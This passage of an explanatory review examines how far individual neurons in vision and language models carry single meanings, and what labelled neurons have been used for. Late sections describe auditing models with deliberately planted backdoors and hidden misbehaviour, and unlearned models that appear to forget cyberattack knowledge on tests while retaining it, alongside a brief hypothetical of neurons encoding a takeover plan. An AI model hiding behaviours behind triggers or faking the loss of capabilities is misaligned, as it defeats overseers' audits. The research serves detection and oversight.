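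These extra pictures matter more than the phrase itself, because the V-shape label predicts a response to a pool table and "cats and cars" doesn't. The dobermann is also useful, because the neuron doesn't respond to its face, which lacks the right outline. But the new label could still be too broad if the neuron fires much more strongly on cats and cars than on other V shapes. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

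He also rejects the superposition reading of the car circuit. For superposition to be useful, some later neuron has to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata found no neuron that did, and knows of no circuit published since then with that structure.

InceptionV1's last layer was a larger problem because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, which made its deep layers learn badly. He retrained it with improvements common in later networks, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had found a smaller effect in language models in 2022, when a different activation function raised the share of neurons that passed their quick test from 35% to 60%. They warned that the change might also make other features harder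 to find.

Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition explained the messy neurons, neurons in the smaller versions should respond to more unrelated things, but he found that they covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. This is his best argument against superposition in that network, because the two theories predict different results. It doesn't settle the question for language models, which have far more to store.

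### Neurons that branch into related meanings

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one trigger and adds others that are close to it, then more that are close to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find the first and last triggers unrelated.

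Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on apparently random strings of characters in web addresses. The strings were in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Cammarata decoded them and found "pr" words, and he found the same when he translated the Bengali. An explainer that couldn't translate Bengali or decode Base64 would have listed three unrelated triggers.

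The idea goes back to 2021, when OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* described a neuron in CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The pictures look nothing alike, but the connection is obvious to anyone who knows the character. OpenAI called such neurons extreme cases of "multi-faceted neurons", which respond to several distinct forms of one idea.

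A neuron with branching triggers still needs several labels. A reader who sees only "iy" won't expect "do it yourself", so a useful description has to list the main branches. But the list is easier to find when the triggers are neighbours, because knowing one helps an explainer guess the next. Under superposition, a network could have put almost any two rare things together, so knowing one wouldn't help the explainer guess the other.

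### Superposition in the running state

The two views may be compatible, because superposition could occur in one part of a model but not another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) expects a transformer at or near full capacity to use something like superposition in its running state, but not in its MLP neurons.

The running state has much less room. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it has 4,096 numbers for each token, and all 458,752 neurons in the 32 layers add their outputs to it. These numbers also have no activation function of their own, and in this respect they resemble the 30 "neurons" of Anthropic's toy network more than MLP neurons do.

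Linsefors also argues that using superposition everywhere would produce too much noise from collisions like the one between A and C above, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. There is also some direct evidence from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. It finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more under superposition.

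### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

The figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. A neuron that activates positively for ships and negatively for tax law would count as two poles with one meaning each. If 90% of poles have one meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one meaning each in only 81% of neurons, so "90% of neurons have one meaning" would misstate the result.

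Cammarata says himself that the number depends on several choices:

- How far down the activation range to look. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. One for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him.
- Where to set the cut-off. A fixed percentile treats every neuron alike, while a share of each neuron's highest activation allows for how often it naturally fires. He prefers to follow the individual neuron.
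- What to count as one thing. Closely related idioms in two languages could be one job or two.

His tool also made mistakes in the other direction. It used only the text before each firing as context, so it reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron that were often cases where the next word was "boat". When he examined small samples more closely, using only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall figure because early readers wanted one, but advises against treating it as precise.

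The 97% includes every neuron that isn't an arbitrary mixture, while the 90% includes only those with one main job. The 7% difference consists of neurons with two related jobs, each of which needs a second label. On the question of whether superposition is real, these neurons support Cammarata's position.

### Why 1.7% and 70% are different measures

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL. In a random sample of 500 of its neurons, he now finds that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The article compares this with the 1.7% that OpenAI's project interpreted in 2023. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a 40-fold improvement, even though the model is the same.

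The 1.7% is the share of neurons for which GPT-4, using the label to predict activations token by token, captured more than half the variance. The 70% is the share that have one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning even if its label captures half the variance or less. For example, a neuron might fire only on words for ships, but more strongly on some than on others, while a simulator given the label "ships" predicts the same activation for all of them.

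| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 9 | 6 |
| ferry | 3 | 6 |
| canoe | 1 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 |

The label matches every firing, with no false alarms. But the correlation is 39 / √(62.8 × 54), or 0.67, so the label explains only 45% of the variance. This neuron would count towards the 70% but not the 1.7%.

Conversely, a label that names both meanings of a two-meaning neuron could predict its activations very well, and would count towards the 1.7%.

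The tools changed too. GPT-4 wrote the 2023 labels from five excerpts, while Cammarata had much stronger models to help him in 2026. Some of the difference is therefore real progress, but nobody can tell how much from these two numbers. Chance would move a figure of 70% from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points either way, so sample size is not the main problem. A fair comparison would apply both measures to the same 500 neurons, using both the old labels and new ones.

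### Removing the weak activations

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues followed the essay with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts. For each token, a part of the layer called the router selects a few experts to run. One shared expert also runs on every token, and the rest are inactive.

The researchers tested how much the model depends on weak activations. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

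Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss started at 2, a rise of 2.9% would take it to 2.058. The typical probability given to the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%, which is a small change given how much was removed.

An average can hide large effects on a few tokens, though. If the whole rise fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would increase from 2 to 7.8, and the probability of the right answer would drop from 13.5% to about 0.04%. The weak activations could therefore be essential for some text even if they hardly matter for most of it.

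The result shows that a description of a neuron's strong activations covers most of what affects the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile at the positive end and below the 3rd at the negative end. The result doesn't directly show whether those activations share a meaning, since a neuron could have only a few strong activations and still have them on both trains and caterpillars.

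### Grouping firings by what they do

To find out how many meanings a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues compared its connections each time it fired, rather than the texts that activated it. They traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped the cases with similar connections into what they call modes.

This can produce different groups from grouping by text. The neuron for "cup" would have one mode if the same earlier neurons drove it in both recipes and football reports, and later neurons used its output in the same way. A neuron could have two modes on texts that look alike if the model uses its output for different purposes.

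Most of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The rest had a few modes that the method could identify. One neuron, for example, mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but claim that a short description can cover the firings that matter.

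Modes are useful for learning how the model uses a neuron, and they avoid some arguments over whether two texts share a theme. But they need much more computation than sorting passages with an embedding model, and the number of modes still depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as the same mode. A neuron with "one mode that accounts for nearly all of the effect" can also have rare modes that a one-line label would omit. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of Cammarata's "one main job" than to a strict test of whether a neuron ever does anything else.

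### Neel Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

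He also doubts that labels for single neurons are enough. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the article's example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be right without revealing the plan. Tracing connections between neurons, as Tigges and colleagues do, partly addresses this objection, but it has to work for combinations that researchers haven't thought to look for.

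### The test on 23 open models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model. The group took 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each one, the researchers fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep.

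In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
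| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports the idea that neurons in larger models are more specialised, but the rising number means a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every label is perfect. A reader can't absorb 286,000 labels for one token, so someone would have to summarise them or pick out the ones that matter for the question.

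The share of active neurons kept in Goodfire's own model also depends on the method of counting. It rose from 7.8% to about 18% when inneratom-ai included the shared expert. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowered the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

Neurons in a mixture of experts may look selective partly because the router sends each expert only a narrow range of text. In two such models, the researchers grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling, so the result may not apply to that model.

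None of this tests whether a neuron has one main function. A model could need 286,000 neurons with clear meanings, or a few hundred with very mixed meanings. The group plans to examine Cammarata's 90% figure in a separate labelling study.

### What the disagreement is about

Some of the dispute is about what counts as one concept. A single phrase, such as "long things made of segments", can describe the imagined neuron for trains and caterpillars. The phrase might identify a real shared feature, like the V shape, or it might hide the fact that the neuron has two meanings. Testing the neuron on new inputs can settle this. If it also fires on bamboo and strings of sausages, the phrase has correctly predicted its behaviour, but if it doesn't, the phrase is too broad and two labels would be better. This test doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how similar two triggers must be.

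Shone and Dunlap instead judge a neuron by what it adds to the output, and by that standard they found unrelated concepts together in at most about 1% of cases. This result doesn't establish how many input labels a pipeline should write for each neuron.

The sides also disagree about weak activations. Cammarata and his colleagues concentrate on strong ones because these have most of the effect, while Elhage and colleagues saw the weak ones as a reason for pessimism. Both can be right about the same neuron. A researcher can ignore most of a neuron's weak activations when studying what it usually contributes, but not when trying to rule out a rare behaviour. Even if average loss rises by only 2.9%, the weak activations could still determine the answer on a few inputs.

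The hardest disagreement is over whether a mostly correct label is good enough. It usually is for finding neurons to study, but guaranteeing something about the model's behaviour requires much more accurate labels. If an explanation relies on 100 neurons and each label independently has a 95% chance of being right in a given case, the chance that all 100 are right is about 0.6%.

Cammarata expects the errors to become easier to find as researchers label more of the network. He compares it to a crossword, where each answer limits what its neighbours can be. A neuron labelled "ships" would look suspicious if all the neurons feeding it concerned tax law. This would catch isolated mistakes but would be less likely to reveal gaps common to every label. For example, if the probing dataset lacked some kind of text, the labels would all be incomplete in the same way and so still be consistent with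 each other.

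## What labelled neurons have been used for

A label that fails a strict test can still lead someone to the right neuron. How accurate a label has to be depends on its use, so this section covers what people have done with labels and whether they could have done it as well without them.

### Finding face neurons in anonymised models

Researchers have trained image classifiers on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to protect privacy. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN, their captioning method, to check whether blurring stops a classifier from learning to detect faces. They labelled neurons in 12 models trained on the blurred images, and the same neurons in models trained on ordinary ImageNet. They searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and looked at every neuron the search returned.

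The ordinary models had 213 face neurons and the models trained on blurred images had 142, so blurring reduced the number by only about a third. Several of the 142 responded mainly, but not only, to women's faces or to Asian faces.

Both counts are probably too low because MILAN sometimes gives vague labels, and the search would have missed a face neuron labelled "similar color patterns". This affects both groups of models, so the comparison is more reliable than either count. The audit also doesn't show that the classifiers use these neurons to make decisions. Testing that would require switching the neurons off and seeing what changes.

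### Deleting neurons that respond to text

In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues switched off neurons in a classifier they had deliberately trained to rely on a misleading clue. They used ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each, and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half of the training images. On the test images they wrote a random class name, which was usually wrong. The classifier got 58.8% of these images right, compared with 69.9% when the images had no misleading text.

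The researchers examined 1,024 neurons, 300 of which had a label containing "text", "word" or "letter". They switched off each of these 300 alone and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out training images. They then deleted the text neurons one after another, starting with those that had reduced accuracy least when switched off. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, to 63.7%, which recovered about 44% of the lost accuracy.

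The baseline ranked all the neurons in the same way, without using the labels, and deleted the least important. This raised accuracy by less than one point, so most of the improvement came from knowing which neurons responded to text.

However, they used the misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete. Without that information, the gain was 3.1 points, or a net 31 more of the 1,000 test images classified correctly. The ranking may also have limited the gain. The class names on the held-out images were correct, so deleting a text neuron that the classifier relied on heavily would have lowered accuracy there. The procedure would therefore have deleted such a neuron last, even though it was probably harming accuracy most on the test images.

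The researchers also used the wording of labels to study which neurons matter. They labelled every neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and deleted 2% at a time, ordered by features of the label such as its number of adjectives. Accuracy fell much faster when they started with neurons whose labels were rich in adjectives or prepositions than when they deleted neurons at random. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose labels combined very different things, like "dog faces and cupcakes". This could partly be an effect of depth, because adjectives were most common in labels from early layers and odd combinations in labels from late ones. If deleting early neurons generally does more damage, the same pattern would appear even if wording were unrelated to importance.

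### Looking for biases nobody planted

In an ordinary classifier, nobody knows in advance which misleading clues to look for. Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA, their agent that runs experiments on neurons, to search for spurious features and biases. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* builds on MAIA's tools and defines the task more precisely. Its agent looks for features that raise the classifier's confidence but apply to only part of a class, and features that lower its confidence even though the object is present. The instructions include the example of a dog classifier that prefers white dogs.

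The classifier's confidence in a class comes from an output neuron, so an agent can study it with much the same tools it uses on hidden neurons. For example, it can change a dog's colour in an image and see whether the confidence falls. Searching a list of labels would be less useful here, because someone would have to suspect that the colour white matters before searching for it.

Labels can also help a person judge whether a classifier relies on an object or on something that merely appears with it. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this on six classes from Salient ImageNet, a dataset that sorts a classifier's features into "core" and "spurious". They chose three classes for which the classifier relies mainly on core features and three for which it relies heavily on spurious ones, and labelled the top five features for each class. For one feature, their method LINE gave "golfcart" and another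 method, DEXTER, gave "tractor". For another feature, LINE gave "pickup" and DEXTER gave "truck". From either label in each pair, a reader could tell that the feature is a vehicle and not part of the background, which may be precise enough for this purpose. The six classes illustrate the approach but are too few to show how often it would reveal a bias.

Human labels of spurious features in one network may be reusable for another. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a method called SpuFix, which starts with directions in a ResNet-50 that people have marked as spurious or valid. It then finds and removes the directions in another classifier that are most active on the same images as the spurious ones. The human labels also made it possible to build a test set of images that show only the spurious features of 100 ImageNet classes.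 If a classifier still recognises the class in these images, it must be relying on those features.

Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to models that predict land cover, such as forest or farmland, for sustainability work. Users could check the labels to see whether a neuron responds to the land itself or to something incidental in the images. The method is harder to apply here because its image generator may produce poor images of land seen from above.

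### Tracing an answer through a language model

Arora and colleagues used neurons to trace how a language model produces an answer. They looked for a small circuit that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task, and tested whether circuits of neurons could be as small as circuits of SAE features.

They began with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". An attribution method estimates how much each neuron contributes to this preference, and the researchers keep the neurons with the highest estimates. They fix all the others at their average activations and measure

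faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term in the faithfulness formula is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The baseline is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 5, the baseline by 1 and the circuit by 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. A reverse test fixes only the circuit's neurons at their averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should fall to the baseline value.

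About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, averaged over four kinds of sentence. Circuits of features from SAEs trained on the MLP layers were about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons represented neurons by the MLP layer's output, which adds together the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAEs and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

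Using neurons also avoids the need to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE reproduces the model's activations imperfectly, so a circuit of SAE features may need an extra term to account for the error. However, the test sentences follow simple templates, and the result may not hold for less regular tasks.

None of this required labels, but they became useful when Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The trace found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, but without labels it would have produced only a list of neuron numbers and contributions.

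The researchers looked up the labels Choi and colleagues had released for this model and chose 23 neurons whose labels were especially meaningful. They sorted these neurons into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those in an earlier study that used learned features, instead of neurons, from a different model.

Some of the labels fitted only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers therefore tested the groups by multiplying their activations by a number between −4 and 4. For all six groups except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one.

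The researchers used the labels to propose what each step might be, then tested this by changing groups of neurons and observing how the model's answers changed. Without that test, the six groups would be much less convincing, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons and already knew which groups the earlier study had found. A stricter test would also change groups of equally influential neurons whose labels didn't fit the proposed steps.

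They then scaled the activation of the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group on 50 similar questions. On most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but they copied activations from other prompts instead of scaling them.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that 257 neurons are still too many for a person to absorb, and they call for better descriptions and automatic ways to group neurons.

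### Detecting harmful text and steering a model

Safety researchers usually detect harmful text by training tools such as classifiers on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether a model's existing neurons could detect harmful text without such examples. If a neuron already fires on instructions for making weapons, its activation can serve as a warning signal.

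To build detectors from labelled neurons, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated labels, and J-lens readings of the tokens they promote. The detectors generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when nobody has collected labelled examples yet.

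Shone and Dunlap also added neurons' output vectors to the model's running state to change its behaviour, which worked about as well as trained steering methods. For steering, J-lens readings matter more than labels that describe when a neuron fires.

### Auditing models after further training

The same researchers compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. They used models with deliberately planted flaws. Some had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Others had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's output that didn't mention it. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did in the original model. If this holds generally, labels for the original model should still be useful for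 the fine-tuned one.

They also examined "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the researchers tested 23 public models that had undergone unlearning, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for cyberattacks. On the standard test, accuracy had fallen towards chance. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

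The neurons helped explain how a model could fail the test while keeping the knowledge. In models treated with the methods that looked best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before treatment, but still fired weakly on other text. Their output disrupted the calculation of the answer, much as a backdoor would. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

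With other unlearning methods, the model appeared to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. The study shows that a low score on the usual test is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. As Infobae notes, it didn't test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

### How accurate the labels had to be

These projects relied on labels to very different degrees.

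| Use | What the labels did | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting face neurons | Produced a shortlist | A person looked at every neuron on it |
| Deleting text neurons | Decided which neurons could be deleted | Accuracy on test images |
| Comparing neurons by the wording of their labels | Supplied the data | A comparison with random deletion |
| Tracing the Dallas answer | Suggested a role for each neuron | Changing the neurons' activations |
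| Detecting harmful text | Helped choose the neurons | Comparison with other detectors |
| Studying unlearning | Could help interpret the altered neurons | Restoring those neurons |

The comparison by label wording depended most on the labels, because deleting random neurons can't show whether a label is wrong. Deleting text neurons required labels that were right fairly often, but not always. A detector chosen without labelled examples is riskier in practice than in a study, because its user has no way to measure its mistakes.

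In the face audit and the Dallas trace, a wrong label wasted only a little of the researchers' time, but a poor label could have kept a relevant neuron off the shortlist. Someone trying to show that a model has no face neurons would therefore need much more complete labels than someone looking for a few examples.

### Reading a label in a public catalogue

Several sets of labels are free to browse, including those on Neuronpedia, the website whose test items Chen examined. Neuronpedia covers many models, and a unit can have labels from more than one explainer.

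| Catalogue | Subject model | Who or what wrote the labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release (2023) | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 |
| Choi and colleagues' database (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | An explainer model fine-tuned for the task |
| Tigges and colleagues' neuron atlas (2026) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AI research agents |
| Neuronpedia | Many | Varies, with the explainer named beside the label |

The explainer's name matters because a newer model might write a much better label for a neuron that GPT-4 described badly in 2023. Generating a new label is therefore worthwhile before concluding that the neuron has no clear meaning.

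Arora and colleagues refer to the neuron that switched answers from capitals to states as L23/N8079−, meaning the negative pole of neuron 8079 in layer 23. Its label, 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', describes when the neuron fires but not its effect, which is to help the model name the capital. To find that effect, a reader would have to look at the tokens the neuron promotes, which Neuronpedia lists for many units, or change its activation and see what the model writes.
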